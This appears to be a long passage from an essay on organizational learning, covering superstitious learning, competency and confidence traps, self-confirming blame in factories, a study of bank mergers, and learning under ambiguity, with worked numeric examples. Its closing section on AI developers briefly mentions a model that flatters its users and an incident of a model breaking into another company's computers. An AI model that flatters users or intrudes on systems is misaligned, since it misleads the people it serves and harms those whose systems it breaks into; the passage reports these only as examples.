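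Since the expected value of p never changes, and p ends up near 0 or 1, the chance of a final commitment to the first routine equals the current value of p. It is 50% at the start and 74.4% after the three early choices. By then there is also about a one-in-four chance that the managers will never use the second routine again. Levitt and March say more generally that early and fairly arbitrary actions determine the commitment more than any information from the situation does. Another chain could commit to the opposite routine and have an equally perfect record to justify it.

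The commitment does no harm while the two routines are equally good. But suppose the second would earn twice as much, and both still meet a low target. Managers who notice only whether they met the target will follow the same path as before, so half of all such chains will settle on the worse routine. Practice can then entrench the mistake through what Levitt and March call a competency trap, in which people become skilled at an inferior procedure and never use the better one enough for it to become rewarding. Managers caught in this trap may mistake the old routine for the better one because it does work better for them at the moment.

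### When every routine fails

When every choice fails, the rule works in reverse. Choosing the first routine now lowers p to 0.8p, and choosing the second raises it to p + 0.2(1 − p). The expected change is 0.2(1 − 2p), which moves p toward 0.5 on average, so any preference tends to disappear. Managers who start at p = 0.9 will on average be at 0.74 after one failure and about 0.64 after two.

They never settle on one routine, and in the long run they switch on about 58% of occasions, more often than if they tossed a coin each time. Every switch has a sensible explanation, because they are abandoning something that has just failed. Levitt and March say that the feeling of learning is as powerful and as misleading here as it is under constant success. Levitt and March also warn that organizations that keep changing a situation before anyone can understand it are likely to drift at random instead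 of improving.

### Targets that move too fast or too slowly

Success can also lose its meaning because of how an organization adjusts its aspiration level. A simple version of the moving average is

A(t+1) = (1 − w)A(t) + wP(t),

where A(t) is the target in month t, P(t) is performance in that month, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the target follows performance. Suppose a restaurant aims to sell 1,000 hamburgers a day and sells 1,100. If w is 0.1, next month's target is 1,010. If w is 0.9, it is 1,090.

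When w is close to 1, the target is almost the same as last month's result, so success means little more than beating last month. If sales vary randomly around a steady average, either of two months is equally likely to be the better one, so the chance of success is close to one half. Success is more likely after a failure, however, because a month that fell short of the one before was probably a poor month, and the next is likely to beat it. When w equals 1, success follows failure two times in three. A manager who introduces a new procedure after every failure will therefore usually see sales improve, even if none of the procedures has any effect.

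Slow targets cause a different problem when average sales change. While the average is stable, a slow target also settles near it, and about half of all months beat the target. But suppose a competitor closes and average sales rise permanently from 1,000 to 1,100. With w at 0.9, the gap between average sales and the target shrinks from 100 to 10 after one month and to 1 after two. With w at 0.1, the gap is still about 35 after ten months. For most of a year, the manager will record more successes than failures and can credit them to whatever procedures the restaurant is using. If a new competitor opens instead, the manager will blame those same procedures for a run of failures.

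Choosing a moderate w reduces both problems, but it doesn't show the manager why sales changed. Taking the target from other firms doesn't help either. Levitt and March note that if every firm in an industry aims for the industry average, some are likely to stay above it and others below it for long periods. A restaurant on a busy corner could beat the average for years under a poor manager.

### Why managers may welcome the lesson

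People in organizations often want a particular answer, though none of these mechanisms requires them to. Argyris and Schon give the example of managers who introduce a policy, see profits rise and conclude that the policy was responsible, when the market may simply have improved. They attribute to March the view that such lessons appeal to managers because they support a "myth of managerial control". Owners and boards expect managers to control results, so the belief that managers do so suits everyone, even when it is false.

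The way firms promote people can strengthen the belief. Suppose 1,000 managers each make one important decision a year, the results are pure luck with even odds, and a firm promotes only those who succeed five years running. About 31 managers will reach the top with perfect records, and none will have met the many colleagues who made similar decisions and failed. Real careers also depend on skill, which makes it harder for the winners to see how much of their success was luck. Levitt and March say that promotion on performance gives top executives a partly superstitious confidence and leads them to overestimate how far they can control risks.

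Failure doesn't necessarily correct a wrong lesson. According to Levitt and March, leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces. Supporters of a failed policy are likely to say that the organization didn't pursue it vigorously enough. A manager who reasons in both ways can keep a favorite policy whatever the results.

Organizations have some protection against superstitious learning that individuals lack. People who opposed a policy have good reason to doubt its success, and new leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did. These doubters are biased too, since opponents of the leadership are likely to credit its successes to luck and blame it for failures. But when two biased groups disagree, people are less likely to accept either group's explanation without question.

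Argyris and Schon offer the myth of control as an untested explanation. Some managers who credit their own policies may do so because those are the causes they know best. A motive isn't necessary, since the managers in the two-routine model had no stake in either routine and still became committed to one.

### When a false lesson is worth the risk

Superstition can be reasonable. The biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko modeled it in 2009 as a kind of bet, which Inside Science illustrates with a mouse that hears a rustle in the grass and bets that it's a cat. *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information* makes a similar argument about mistaking a branch for a snake, because running from a branch wastes a little energy but ignoring a snake can be fatal.

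The animal should run if qL is greater than c, where q is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss that running would prevent, and c is the loss from running itself. If being caught is 1,000 times as bad as running, it should run whenever the danger is more likely than one in 1,000. An animal that follows this rule will be wrong nearly every time it runs from a faint noise, but it will still be better off than one that waits for proof.

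Some organizational superstitions pass this test. After one bad week, a restaurant manager might come to believe that cooks should wash their hands an extra time before handling buns. The extra washing takes a few seconds and could do a lot of good, so the manager can be right to insist on it even if it has nothing to do with what caused the bad week.

But the argument justifies false alarms, and constant success tends to produce the opposite mistake of missing a real danger. Managers who take years without an outbreak as proof that a short cooking time is safe are like a mouse that has crossed the yard ten times without meeting a cat and decides that there isn't one. Suppose a chain's cooking gives it a 5% chance of an outbreak each year. It has about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without one, so a clean decade is weak evidence of safety. If the managers are wrong, the result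 is an outbreak, while the precaution they gave up may have cost very little. The same inequality that supports false alarms therefore counts against this kind of lesson.

The bet justifies starting a precaution, but not keeping it forever. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an extra step prevents a loss of 20 a month, and the step costs 1 a month. The expected benefit is 2 a month, so the organization should adopt it. But if leaving the step out for one month would show whether it works, that test has an expected cost of 1 and then saves an average of 0.9 a month, because there is a 90% chance that the organization can drop the step. The test recovers its cost by the second month afterward. It would take longer with noisy results, but a step that nobody plans to review would still be a poor investment.

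Even pigeons can use such information when they have it. Inside Science describes a 1977 experiment in which Peter Killeen had pigeons judge whether they had caused an event or it had happened at random, and they did about as well as people. A mouse has no safe way to check whether a rustle is a cat, but a chain with hundreds of restaurants can drop a harmless ritual in a few of them and compare the results. It would be unacceptable to test a shorter cooking time by waiting to see who fell ill, but measuring the temperature inside a patty is safe and quick, and it gives better information about the cooking time than years without an outbreak.

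## Evidence of superstitious learning in workplaces and firms

Skinner knew that his pigeons were wrong because he had set the timer himself. Researchers who study superstitious learning at work rarely have this advantage, which is probably one reason field studies are scarce. In 2005, Zollo presented his study of bank mergers as the first empirical confirmation of superstitious learning in an organization.

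### Technicians and their first scanner

The true cause is clear in a case that the organization researcher Stephen Barley described in 1988. He studied technicians at two radiology departments that had just acquired their first CT scanner, which uses a computer to build images of the inside of the body from X-rays. The technicians had all used X-ray machines, but most had never worked with a computer. Over nine months, Barley recorded 65 occasions when they tried to correct a malfunction.

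When the technicians didn't understand a fault, they often explained it by analogy with mechanical devices they knew. Once, when the scanner displayed the message "open file failure", a technician said that the heads had probably hit a scratch on the hard disk and skipped, as a record player does. She restarted the computer and scanned the patient again. In fact, a software bug that appeared only under certain conditions had stopped the computer from closing an image file properly.

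Restarting made sense under either explanation, so being able to carry on afterward didn't show her which was right. Later failures might have, because a scratch should bring the message back whenever the computer uses that part of the disk, while a bug should bring it back whenever the same conditions recur. But she had a patient to scan, and her explanation gave her no reason to investigate, since nobody can remove a scratch from a disk.

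Her lesson was superstitious in Levitt and March's broad sense, because restarting helped, but not for the reason she thought. The mistake was harmless as long as restarting was enough. It would have mattered more if it had kept her from reporting the fault to someone who could correct the software. Barley treated the technicians' rituals and magical thinking as pragmatic ways of coping with a machine they had to keep running. His observations show how such a belief arises, but the 65 attempted repairs are not a count of superstitions, and two departments are too few to show how common the problem is.

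### Blame that confirms itself

Employees respond to what their managers believe about them. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, describe how this can make a false belief look true. They studied two improvement programs at the electronics division of a US car maker, mainly through 64 interviews with 56 people, from machine operators to the executive who had led both programs.

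The loop begins when a production line misses its target. Managers have to decide whether the workers aren't trying hard enough or the process is faulty, for example because a worn tool spoils one part in ten. Low effort is the more obvious explanation, because effort comes just before output, in the same place, and the two rise and fall together. The worn tool may be hidden inside a machine, and the cause of the wear may date back months. People also tend to attribute others' behavior to character rather than circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error.

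Managers who blame poor results on a lack of effort then apply pressure, by punishing missed targets or watching people more closely. One boss made a project manager phone in a status report every hour until a late prototype met its specifications. Workers who are already fully occupied can produce more only by giving something up, so they cut maintenance, training and experiments, and are reluctant to tell their supervisors. Output rises, and because the managers don't see these cuts, they conclude that the workers had been holding back.

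Suppose an operator works 40 hours a week, spends four of them on maintenance, and makes ten parts an hour in the rest, of which 10% are defective. That gives 324 good parts a week. Under pressure, the operator skips maintenance, and good output rises to 360. But the defect rate then climbs by one percentage point a week, so good output falls by four parts each week. It stays above its old level for nine weeks and drops below it in the eleventh. By then the managers have had two months of evidence that pressure works. They are unlikely to trace the decline to a decision they made in the first week, and more likely to think that the operator is slacking again.

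In time, the managers' belief can become partly true. Under pressure and close monitoring, people may be able to meet their targets only by breaking the rules. Supervisors in the division's plants secretly stockpiled unfinished parts so they could run a line at its full 800 units a day when the schedule called for only 700. Engineers reported design phases as complete when they weren't, and one recalled that people called the weekly review meeting the "liar's club". A manager who discovered any of this had real evidence of dishonesty that the controls had helped to cause.

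One of the two programs cut the average time a product spent in the factory from about 15 days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. It also freed so much floor space that the division no longer needed two of five planned plants. The other program aimed to speed up product development, but none of the engineers interviewed thought it had materially changed their jobs. Its leaders blamed a lack of discipline among the engineers, and the manager in charge contrasted "western" engineers with the Japanese and Germans.

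Repenning and Sterman attribute the different results mainly to delays. In the factories, the benefits of a better process appeared within months, when little else had changed, so managers could see what had produced them. A development project took more than three years, and shifting engineers from design work to improvement slowed it immediately. By the time any benefit arrived, the staff, technology and competition had also changed. The theory therefore predicts that managers will make this mistake most often where improvements pay off slowly, conditions vary a lot in the meantime, and people have little spare time.

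Each step of the loop is plausible, but the study is weaker evidence that managers were mistaken. Repenning and Sterman acknowledge that they looked at only two programs in one organization and that hindsight may have affected people's accounts. In the factories, the large gains that followed changes to the process are good evidence that the process had been at fault, but managers there revealed little about whom they had blamed beforehand. In product development, managers openly blamed the engineers, but there was little data to show that the managers were wrong. The engineers said they didn't have enough time, but they also had an interest in the answer.

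One factory supervisor credited the program's success there to abandoning the theory that "someone is screwing up, let's go beat them up". This suggests that managers in the plants had once believed the theory, but the evidence is one person's recollection from after the program had succeeded.

### The confidence trap

Zollo instead asked whether managers who thought well of their past decisions went on to get worse results, which he could study without establishing the cause of each outcome. Mergers suit this question because managers have to make many connected decisions in a short time, so it is hard to know which ones mattered. It is also hard to know how well a merger went, because the buyer's accounts combine the acquired firm's results with its own.

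Experience, he argues, can increase both competence and confidence in that competence. By competence he means understanding which actions lead to which results, and not just being able to carry out the task. A confidence trap occurs when confidence grows faster with experience than competence does, or

dConfidence/dExperience > dCompetence/dExperience.

Superstitious learning is more likely when outcomes are ambiguous. Managers who can't tell how well their last ten mergers went may judge their skill by how many they have done. Zollo gives the example of Banc One, an American bank with long experience of moving the banks it bought onto its own computer systems. It then acquired a Colorado bank that was already partway through changing systems. Banc One tried to complete that change and its own conversion at the same time, and a long period of instability followed. Overconfidence in established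 routines is one possible explanation, but a single failure can't confirm it.

A company can also be very good at a task while its managers remain rightly unsure why, which Zollo calls "humble learning". Intel's managers were not sure what gave their chip factories such high yields, so when they built a new one they copied everything, including the color of the walls and the size of the screws.

### Two tests for the trap

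Zollo proposes a weaker and a stronger test. The weaker test is whether a merger tends to perform worse when managers think their past mergers went better. Managers who are pleased with their record may search less for improvements and apply old methods without checking that they fit.

He accepts that the link could have other causes. One is regression to the mean, in which an unusually good or bad run tends to be followed by something closer to average because the run was partly luck. Another is problem-driven search, in which managers who are unhappy with their past mergers look for better methods and then do better. In that case, sensible learning after failure would explain the link without any overconfidence.

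Regression to the mean seems to me the less serious of these objections if the comparison is between banks. It explains why a bank's next merger is likely to fall short of its best ones, but not why that merger should do worse than the next one by a bank with a poor record. If results were all luck, the two banks should do equally well next time, and if skill played any part, the bank with the better record should do better. Problem-driven search, however, does predict a negative link.

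The stronger test is whether favorable opinions of past mergers become more harmful as managers gain merger experience. They should if managers' confidence grows faster than their competence, but they should become less harmful if experience helps managers judge their abilities more accurately.

### What happened at the banks

In 1996 Zollo surveyed the 250 largest US bank holding companies. Of the 164 that had made acquisitions since 1985 and had not been bought themselves, 51 replied. He excluded four that gave incomplete answers and 18 that had made too few acquisitions for him to measure how varied their experience was. This left 29 banks and 167 mergers from 1986 to 1995.

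One senior person at each bank, usually responsible for acquisitions or integrating them, rated the bank's mergers on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Perceived past success was the share of the bank's earlier mergers that this person rated "OK" or "great", the top two categories.

He measured actual performance by comparing the buyer's stock return in each of the 36 months after a merger with the average for companies of similar size and ratio of market value to book value, then adding up the differences. The average buyer trailed these companies by about 13 percentage points. The ratings were almost unrelated to this measure, with a correlation of 0.06.

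He controlled for the acquired bank's earlier profitability, whether it operated in the same area as the buyer, how fully the buyer absorbed it, the buyer's size, and the relative size of the two banks. With these controls, a one-standard-deviation difference in perceived past success (about 38 percentage points) was associated with a three-year return about 21 points lower after the current merger. The banks therefore met the weaker test, which requires a negative link. The number of earlier mergers had no clear effect by itself.

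They also showed the pattern that the stronger test is meant to detect. The table shows how much three-year return differed, at different kinds of bank, when perceived past success was one standard deviation higher. I calculated these differences from the coefficients in the 2005 version. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below average.

| Kind of bank | Difference in three-year return |
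|---|---|
| Average in every respect | −14 points |
| Low experience | +4 points |
| High experience | −32 points |
| Highly varied experience | 0 points |
| Many written tools | +5 points |
| High experience and many written tools | −13 points |

Varied experience here means that the bank had bought both strong and weak targets. Zollo measured it as the average difference in rated profitability between pairs of earlier acquisitions. A bank that had bought two targets rated 1 and two rated 3 would score 1.33, and one whose targets all had the same rating would score zero. He expected variety to help because it makes managers less likely to assume that the last merger is a good guide to the next, and gives them contrasting cases that better test their theories.

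The written tools were documents and models for managing mergers, such as checklists, conversion manuals and staffing models. Zollo lists eleven, and the average bank had about five. Preparing them may make managers compare what they did, assess the results and state what they think caused those results. In his estimates, having many of these tools fully offset the harmful effect of perceived success.

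That is true for a bank with average experience, but the last row of the table shows that a bank with high experience and many tools was still about as exposed as the average bank. It would have needed roughly all eleven tools to cancel the effect. Banks with more experience tended to have more tools, so this combination was not unusual.

Zollo published the study in 2009 as *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, with the same main findings. In an article for Bocconi University, Todesco extends the argument to turnarounds, reorganizations and partnerships, and warns that Sergio Marchionne's success in reviving Fiat might be a poor guide to reviving Chrysler. This extension is reasonable, but evidence from bank mergers can't show whether it is right.

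### Other ways to read the merger results

The stronger test may not rule out problem-driven search as well as it first appears to. By the same coefficients, one standard deviation more experience (about ten mergers) went with returns 11 points lower at banks with a high opinion of their past and 25 points higher at banks with a low one. So more of the pattern came from dissatisfied banks doing better with experience than from satisfied banks doing worse.

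A confidence trap could explain both halves, if dissatisfaction kept managers from becoming overconfident while they learned. But experienced managers might simply be better at fixing problems once they notice them. That would make the negative link stronger as experience increased, even if no one was overconfident.

Another difficulty is that managers rated all of their mergers in 1996, so we can't tell from the rating of a 1987 merger what anyone at the bank believed when it made its next acquisition in 1988. Someone disappointed by a recent merger might remember the earlier ones more favorably, which would also produce a negative link. A survey after each merger would have avoided this problem, but it would have taken ten years.

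The stock measure has problems too. It reflects everything that happened to the buyer over three years, not only the merger. Two mergers by the same bank a year apart also share 24 of their 36 months, so the 167 mergers provide less information than 167 independent cases would. Zollo found much the same results when he allowed for fixed differences between the most active buyers, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't deal with the overlap.

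The near-zero correlation between ratings and returns is hard to interpret for a related reason. Managers may not have known how their mergers had gone, as the theory requires. Or they may have known, and the stock price of a large bank may be a poor guide to whether it integrated a small one successfully.

The banks themselves chose whether to write manuals and whether to buy a mixture of targets. Better-run banks may have done more of both, and might have avoided overconfidence anyway.

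Other research on acquisitions gives the theory limited support. According to Zollo, a 2002 study by Hayward found that buyers with small losses on earlier acquisitions did better on the next one than buyers with gains. This evidence is useful because it relies on how earlier acquisitions performed rather than on what managers later said about them. But a small loss could help by prompting a search for better methods, so the finding doesn't separate the two explanations either. Some studies of acquisition experience alone have found that it helps, others that it harms, and others that it harms at first and helps later.

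I think the merger study is good evidence that satisfaction with past deals was a bad sign at these banks, especially the experienced ones, but weaker evidence that false confidence was the reason.

### The missing comparison

More recent work on teachers sets out what it would take to show that a lesson is false. *Causal illusions in the classroom*, from 2020, uses a measure called Δp, which is the probability of an outcome when people take an action minus its probability when they don't:

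Δp = p(outcome | action) − p(outcome | no action).

If 24 of 30 students improve after a teacher tries a new method, but 80% of similar students improve without it, Δp (the difference between the two improvement rates) is zero and the method has made no difference. A teacher who uses the method with every student sees only the first rate, and each new class can strengthen the false belief that the method works.

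The two groups also have to be alike. If the teacher tries the method on the keenest class, more students may improve even if the method does nothing. And a positive Δp doesn't show why an action works. The scanner technician could have compared restarting with not restarting and correctly concluded that restarting helped, while still believing in the scratch.

The managers in Repenning and Sterman's account would have needed to compare two similar production lines, one under extra pressure and one not, for long enough to see the defects build up. In the example of the operator who skips maintenance, a comparison that ended after two months would have made pressure look better. A factory with several similar lines could run a longer comparison at modest cost. A bank would find this much harder, because it makes each merger only once and may wait years for a similar one.

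## When it is unclear what happened or why

Without a good comparison, a bank's managers may be unable to tell whether a merger succeeded, let alone why. Learning under ambiguity means drawing a lesson anyway. In superstitious learning, people think the evidence is clear, as when sales rise after a campaign and they conclude that the campaign worked. Under ambiguity, the evidence doesn't clearly support any lesson, so people have to interpret it, but they may become just as sure of their interpretation.

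Disagreement, unlike confidence, helps to tell the two breaks apart. When a routine meets its target every time, most people in the organization will draw the same wrong lesson, because they all see the routine followed by success. When results are unclear, people who look at the same record often draw different lessons. Agreement is much weaker evidence, since colleagues who trust the same people can agree about an event that none of them understands.

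### Seeing, liking and trusting

Suppose a hamburger chain installs touch-screen ordering kiosks in 20 restaurants and raises some prices at the same time. Three months later, the average order in those restaurants is 10% larger, but 8% fewer customers are coming in. It isn't clear whether this is a good result, and the kiosks, the prices or the weather could explain either change.

March and Olsen proposed that when it is unclear what happened or why, what people see, what they like and whom they trust all affect one another. People tend to see what they would like to see and what the people they trust see. They also tend to like what those people like, and they come to trust people whose views they share. They credit people they trust with events they like, and blame people they distrust for events they dislike. This is a theory, not a measured result.

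The cashiers in the 20 restaurants trust an experienced manager who opposed the kiosks. They have watched customers struggle with a screen and walk out, and they wouldn't mind if the kiosks failed, because they worry the screens will replace them. When the manager says the kiosks drove customers away, the cashiers readily believe it, and they trust the manager more for having predicted it.

Staff at headquarters trust the technology director, who chose the kiosks. They see the larger orders in sales reports, but they never see anyone walk out. They credit the director with the larger orders and think customers left because of the prices.

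Differences in trust alone can leave the two groups far apart. Suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the kiosks drove customers away. The manager says that they did. The cashiers think the manager is right 90% of the time, so they raise the chance to 90%. Headquarters staff think the manager is right only 40% of the time, so they lower it to 40%. Next, the technology director says the kiosks weren't to blame. Headquarters staff think the director is right 90% of the time, while the cashiers think 40%. The cashiers end up about 93% sure that the kiosks were at fault, and headquarters staff about 7%.

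The only new information is what two people think of the kiosks. It is sensible to give more weight to people who are usually right, so nobody has reasoned badly. The weakness is in how each group arrived at its 90% and 40%. If those figures come from earlier disputes that were just as unclear, the cashiers trust the manager partly because they agreed with the manager before, and this dispute will increase their trust again.

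### Stories that outlast the evidence

Over time, a group's separate explanations can grow into a story about the whole organization. Headquarters staff might say that the restaurants are holding back a modern company, while restaurant staff might say that the managers have never worked in a kitchen. Levitt and March call the assumptions people use to make sense of events "frames". They conclude that what an organization learns seems to depend less on its history than on the frames people use to interpret it.

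Frames last partly because people can change what they do without changing what they believe. The chain could move its kiosks, redesign the screens and station an employee beside them without anyone at headquarters questioning the idea that technology wins customers. People also have interests to protect. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) describes interpretations of history as political because people use them to assign or evade responsibility. Consultants can benefit from an unclear record because it makes a favorite theory easier to promote.

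Leaders often take credit for success and blame others for failure, which is even easier when the facts don't clearly contradict them. Supporters of the kiosks can likewise say that the chain installed too few, or that cashiers didn't encourage customers to use them.

"We didn't do enough of it" is sometimes true. A patient who stops taking an antibiotic after two days and stays ill has learned little about the antibiotic. But the claim can be tested. Suppose customers placed 30% of their orders at the kiosks in some restaurants and 70% in others. If low use was the problem, the restaurants with heavier use should have done better. This evidence would be imperfect, because those restaurants may have younger customers or better managers. But if they did no better, and supporters replied that even 70% was too little, it would be fair to ask what level would be enough, because unless supporters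 can name one, no result could count against the kiosks.

### When two goals give different answers

The disagreement is partly about what the kiosks were supposed to achieve. If orders are 10% larger but there are 8% fewer customers, sales revenue rises by about 1% (1.10 × 0.92 = 1.012). The kiosks have succeeded if the chain wanted larger orders and failed if it wanted more customers, and many chains want both.

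In *The Plural of Goal*, Levinthal and Rerup (2021) distinguish two roles for interpretation in March's work. In his early work, interpretation helps people decide what counts as success on a single measure. In his later work, it also helps them work out their roles, values and identities. An argument about kiosks can thus become one about what kind of restaurant this is and what a cashier's job is.

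Levinthal and Rerup then discuss three ways people respond when their goals conflict, though they don't mean the list to be complete. One is self-enhancement, where people interpret the results to make themselves look good. The technology director might decide that average order size was always the figure that mattered. Another is an open political contest over what the results mean, with finance arguing for order size and marketing for customer numbers. The third, drawn from research on wisdom, is to accept the ambiguity and keep both results in view, either to learn more from them or to understand the experience more fully.

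Self-enhancement is probably the hardest of these to correct, because people can do it without noticing. A contest at least makes both results public, although the more powerful department may win even if it is wrong. Accepting the ambiguity avoids both problems but doesn't settle whether to order more kiosks.

Zollo's study of bank mergers illustrates how inconsistent feedback can be, since managers' ratings were almost unrelated to stock returns. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation that low means they would agree on whether a merger was better or worse than average about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Managers at these banks could therefore have found support for almost any view of a merger by choosing which measure to use. Self-enhancement may have affected the ratings, but a low correlation can't show that it did.

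### Fast learners and false signals

Even people with no stake in the outcome would face a statistical problem. The introduction to *From T mazes to Labyrinths*, a paper on how organizations work out which of their actions deserve credit, lists several things that obscure the link between action and outcome, including random noise, delays, and other people learning at the same time.

Noise is the main difficulty in the simulation in *A model of adaptive organizational search* (Levinthal and March, 1981). Fast learners followed false signals as readily as true ones. The technologies organizations adopted could also improve or decay over time. According to Schulz's summary in *Literature/1975/March*, organizations that started out identical came to specialize in a particular way of searching, and where each ended up depended heavily on its early history.

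In such models, an organization usually moves its belief a fixed fraction, φ, of the way toward each new result, just as a moving-average target follows performance.

Suppose a restaurant is comparing two kiosk layouts. One is truly worth 100 points a month and the other 90, but each month's result varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20. After a long run of results for both, a fast learner with φ = 0.5 will rank the worse layout higher about 27% of the time, and a slow learner with φ = 0.1 about 6% of the time. But if the two layouts swapped values because customers' tastes changed, the fast learner's estimates for the two would on average be equal after one month, while the slow learner's would take until the seventh month to meet.

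Real restaurants rarely collect results for both options every month, because they use the one they prefer. *Cautious Exploitation*, which presents a more recent model, credits Jerker Denrell and March with pointing out in 2001 that organizations tend to stop updating their beliefs about options they have come to dislike. Mistaken bad impressions therefore last longer than mistaken good ones. A restaurant that keeps using a poor layout after a lucky month will probably discover the mistake, but one that drops a good layout after an unlucky month gets no further results to correct its impression.

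The newer model is a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines. An organization chooses repeatedly among many options with random payoffs. It has to find a good one and then stick with it through bad luck. The most effective approach in a wide range of settings was to update beliefs slowly while nearly always choosing the option that currently looked best. With this approach, a single bad result lowers the organization's opinion of an option but doesn't make it switch, while a long run of bad results does.

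Slow learning loses its advantage when one trial is enough to judge an option. Thomas Edison had many light-bulb filaments to test, but he could see at once whether each gave enough light. In problems like his, deliberately trying new options matters more. The best learning speed is also slightly higher when payoffs shift over time.

### Several changes at once

Experience can also be hard to interpret because other people are learning at the same time. Lounamaa and March (1987), in *Adaptive Coordination of a Learning Team*, modeled a team with two members and a coordinator. Each member revises beliefs about the other from experience, while the coordinator adjusts how the two work together. In a restaurant, the members might be a cook and a cashier, and the coordinator their manager. If the cook speeds up in the same week that the manager changes how orders reach the kitchen, the cashier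 may credit the cook for an improvement that the manager made, or credit the manager for one that the cook made.

Lounamaa and March found that learning greatly improved performance in their model, but that it could be confounded when members were biased in assigning credit and blame, all adjusted at the same time, or misread what had happened. They suggest that organizations can often learn better by adapting more slowly, making fewer changes at once and adjusting the size of the changes.

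Noise can turn frequent changes into the random drift that Levitt and March warn about. A manager might try a new procedure every two weeks and keep it if daily sales are higher in the week after the change than in the week before. If each procedure is equally likely to raise or lower true sales by 10 hamburgers a day, and weekly figures vary randomly with a standard deviation of 100, the manager will make the right decision about 53% of the time. After a year and 26 procedures, the average gain is about 7 hamburgers a day, and there is a 37% chance that sales are lower than they would have been with no changes.

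The manager could wait longer and compare 13 weeks before each change with 13 weeks after. This would raise the share of right decisions to 60% and cut the chance of ending the year worse off to 24%. But there would be time for only two changes, so the average gain would fall to about 2 hamburgers a day. In this example, waiting longer makes the manager's lessons more reliable but slows improvement. Levitt and March acknowledge a similar tradeoff, since time spent understanding one situation yields less information about others. Larger changes are easier to judge. If each procedure changed sales by 50 hamburgers instead of 10, the manager would be right 64% of the time after comparing just one week before with one week after, though each mistake would lose five times as many sales.

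Better data would not help if two changes always happened together. Suppose 10% of a restaurant chain's kiosk orders contain a mistake. The chain adds pictures to the menu, which lowers the rate by four percentage points, and at the same time shortens the confirmation screen, which raises it by four, so the rate stays at 10%.

| | Long confirmation screen | Short confirmation screen |
|---|---|---|
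| **No pictures** | 10% | 14% |
| **Pictures** | 6% | 10% |

The chain sees only that its mistake rate was 10% before the changes and is 10% now. Even with a million orders and no noise, it would naturally conclude that neither change matters. It might then keep both, leaving mistakes at 10% when they could be at 6%, or drop both to save trouble and lose the benefit of the pictures. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic faced a related problem when faults in its Claude models overlapped.

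Organizations sometimes try to avoid confusion about causes by dividing the work. Levinthal and March (1993) describe marketing departments that experiment with marketing while production departments experiment with production, each ignoring its effects on the other. This makes causes easier to identify, as long as those effects are small.

Separation can also hide problems. If a factory keeps a stock of half-finished units between two stages, the second stage can keep running when the first breaks down, so the people there may not notice. Without that stock, everyone notices immediately, but several departments may react at once. Levinthal and March conclude that closely linked systems are better for detecting errors, and loosely linked ones for finding their causes.

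### Too few trials

Small samples can hide a real improvement even when an organization makes a single change and nothing else changes. Suppose the kiosks freeze on 2% of orders, and a software update lowers the true rate to 1%. If the chain's engineers check 500 orders before the update and 500 after, they should expect about ten freezes in the first sample and about five in the second.

The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance. For the difference between the two rates it is

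√(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.01 × 0.99/500) ≈ 0.0077,

or about 0.77 percentage points. The true improvement of one point is only about 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about two before they treat a difference as more than chance.

With samples of this size, the engineers have about a one-in-eight chance of counting at least as many freezes after the update as before, and concluding that it failed. A useless update would have about a 15% chance of appearing to prevent five or more freezes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the real improvement by the usual standard, the engineers would need roughly 2,300 orders in each group.

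Levitt and March note that people tend to ignore sample size when they draw conclusions. The way someone describes the result can also reflect what they hoped to find. The technology director can say that freezes fell by half, while the restaurant manager can say that the update made a difference to five orders out of 500. Both descriptions are accurate, but the cashiers can't tell from either one how easily chance could have produced the same numbers.

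### Keeping several explanations alive

Ambiguity can also be useful. An organization that settles on one explanation too early may stop collecting evidence for the others, and if that explanation is wrong, it will have no alternative ready. *James March*, a retrospective on his work, describes him as ambivalent about the ambiguity that persists in learning cycles.

March's 1991 model supports this argument. In it, members of an organization gradually adopt its shared beliefs, while the organization learns from members whose beliefs are more accurate than its own. If members conform too quickly, their differences disappear before the organization has learned from them. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* credits the model with showing that people in an organized system can learn even when causes are quite unclear.

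The model assumes the organization can learn from the members who are closer to the truth. In the kiosk dispute, nobody can tell whether the cashiers or the headquarters staff are closer. Both explanations survive in the chain, but few people seriously consider both.

This affects how much each group would pay to find out which explanation is right. Suppose the right remedy, either better screens or lower prices, is worth $100,000 to the chain and the wrong one is worth nothing. Someone who thinks the two explanations are equally likely expects $50,000 from choosing now, so a trial that settled the question would be worth up to $50,000 to them. The cashiers are 93% sure that the kiosks are at fault, so they expect $93,000 from acting now and would value the trial at $7,000. Headquarters staff are 93% sure of the opposite and would also value it at $7,000. Both groups would therefore reject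 a trial that cost $20,000, though an undecided manager would accept it.

Keeping more than one explanation open is therefore most useful when the decision-makers are themselves unsure and evidence that could change their minds is coming. If next month's figures will be as hard to interpret as this month's, and no trial is possible, the chain gains nothing by waiting and should act on whichever explanation seems more likely.

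## When AI staff see a problem and the company does not act on it

AI developers go through the same learning cycle as other organizations. Researchers form beliefs about a model, for instance that it flatters its users. An individual researcher can flag the problem, test for it or object to a release. The company can train the model further, release it, patch it or withdraw it. The results come back as test scores, user reports and sometimes incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's computers.

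A company usually goes through this cycle at least twice for each model, first before release, when the response comes from tests and a few trial users, and again afterward, when it comes from all the model's users. A problem that the company ignores before release may therefore recur after it, when it affects many more people.

Each of the four breaks would leave different evidence.

| Break | What would show it | What would count against it |
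|---|---|---|
| Role-constrained learning | A researcher's notes from before a launch describe a fault that she didn't report because it was another team's job | Staff regularly report faults outside their own area |
| Audience learning | A tester objected in writing, and nobody can name a decision that the objection affected | The company changed or delayed a release, and records from the time give the objection as the reason |
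| Superstitious learning | Staff credit a fix for a model's better behavior, but the model behaves just as well without it | The bad behavior returns when they remove the fix |
| Learning under ambiguity | Two teams draw opposite lessons from the same results | A test that both teams agreed on beforehand settles the question |

The first two breaks apply only if somebody noticed the problem. Outsiders rarely see a researcher's notes or a tester's objection, so they depend heavily on what companies choose to publish after something goes wrong.

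### The GPT-4o update

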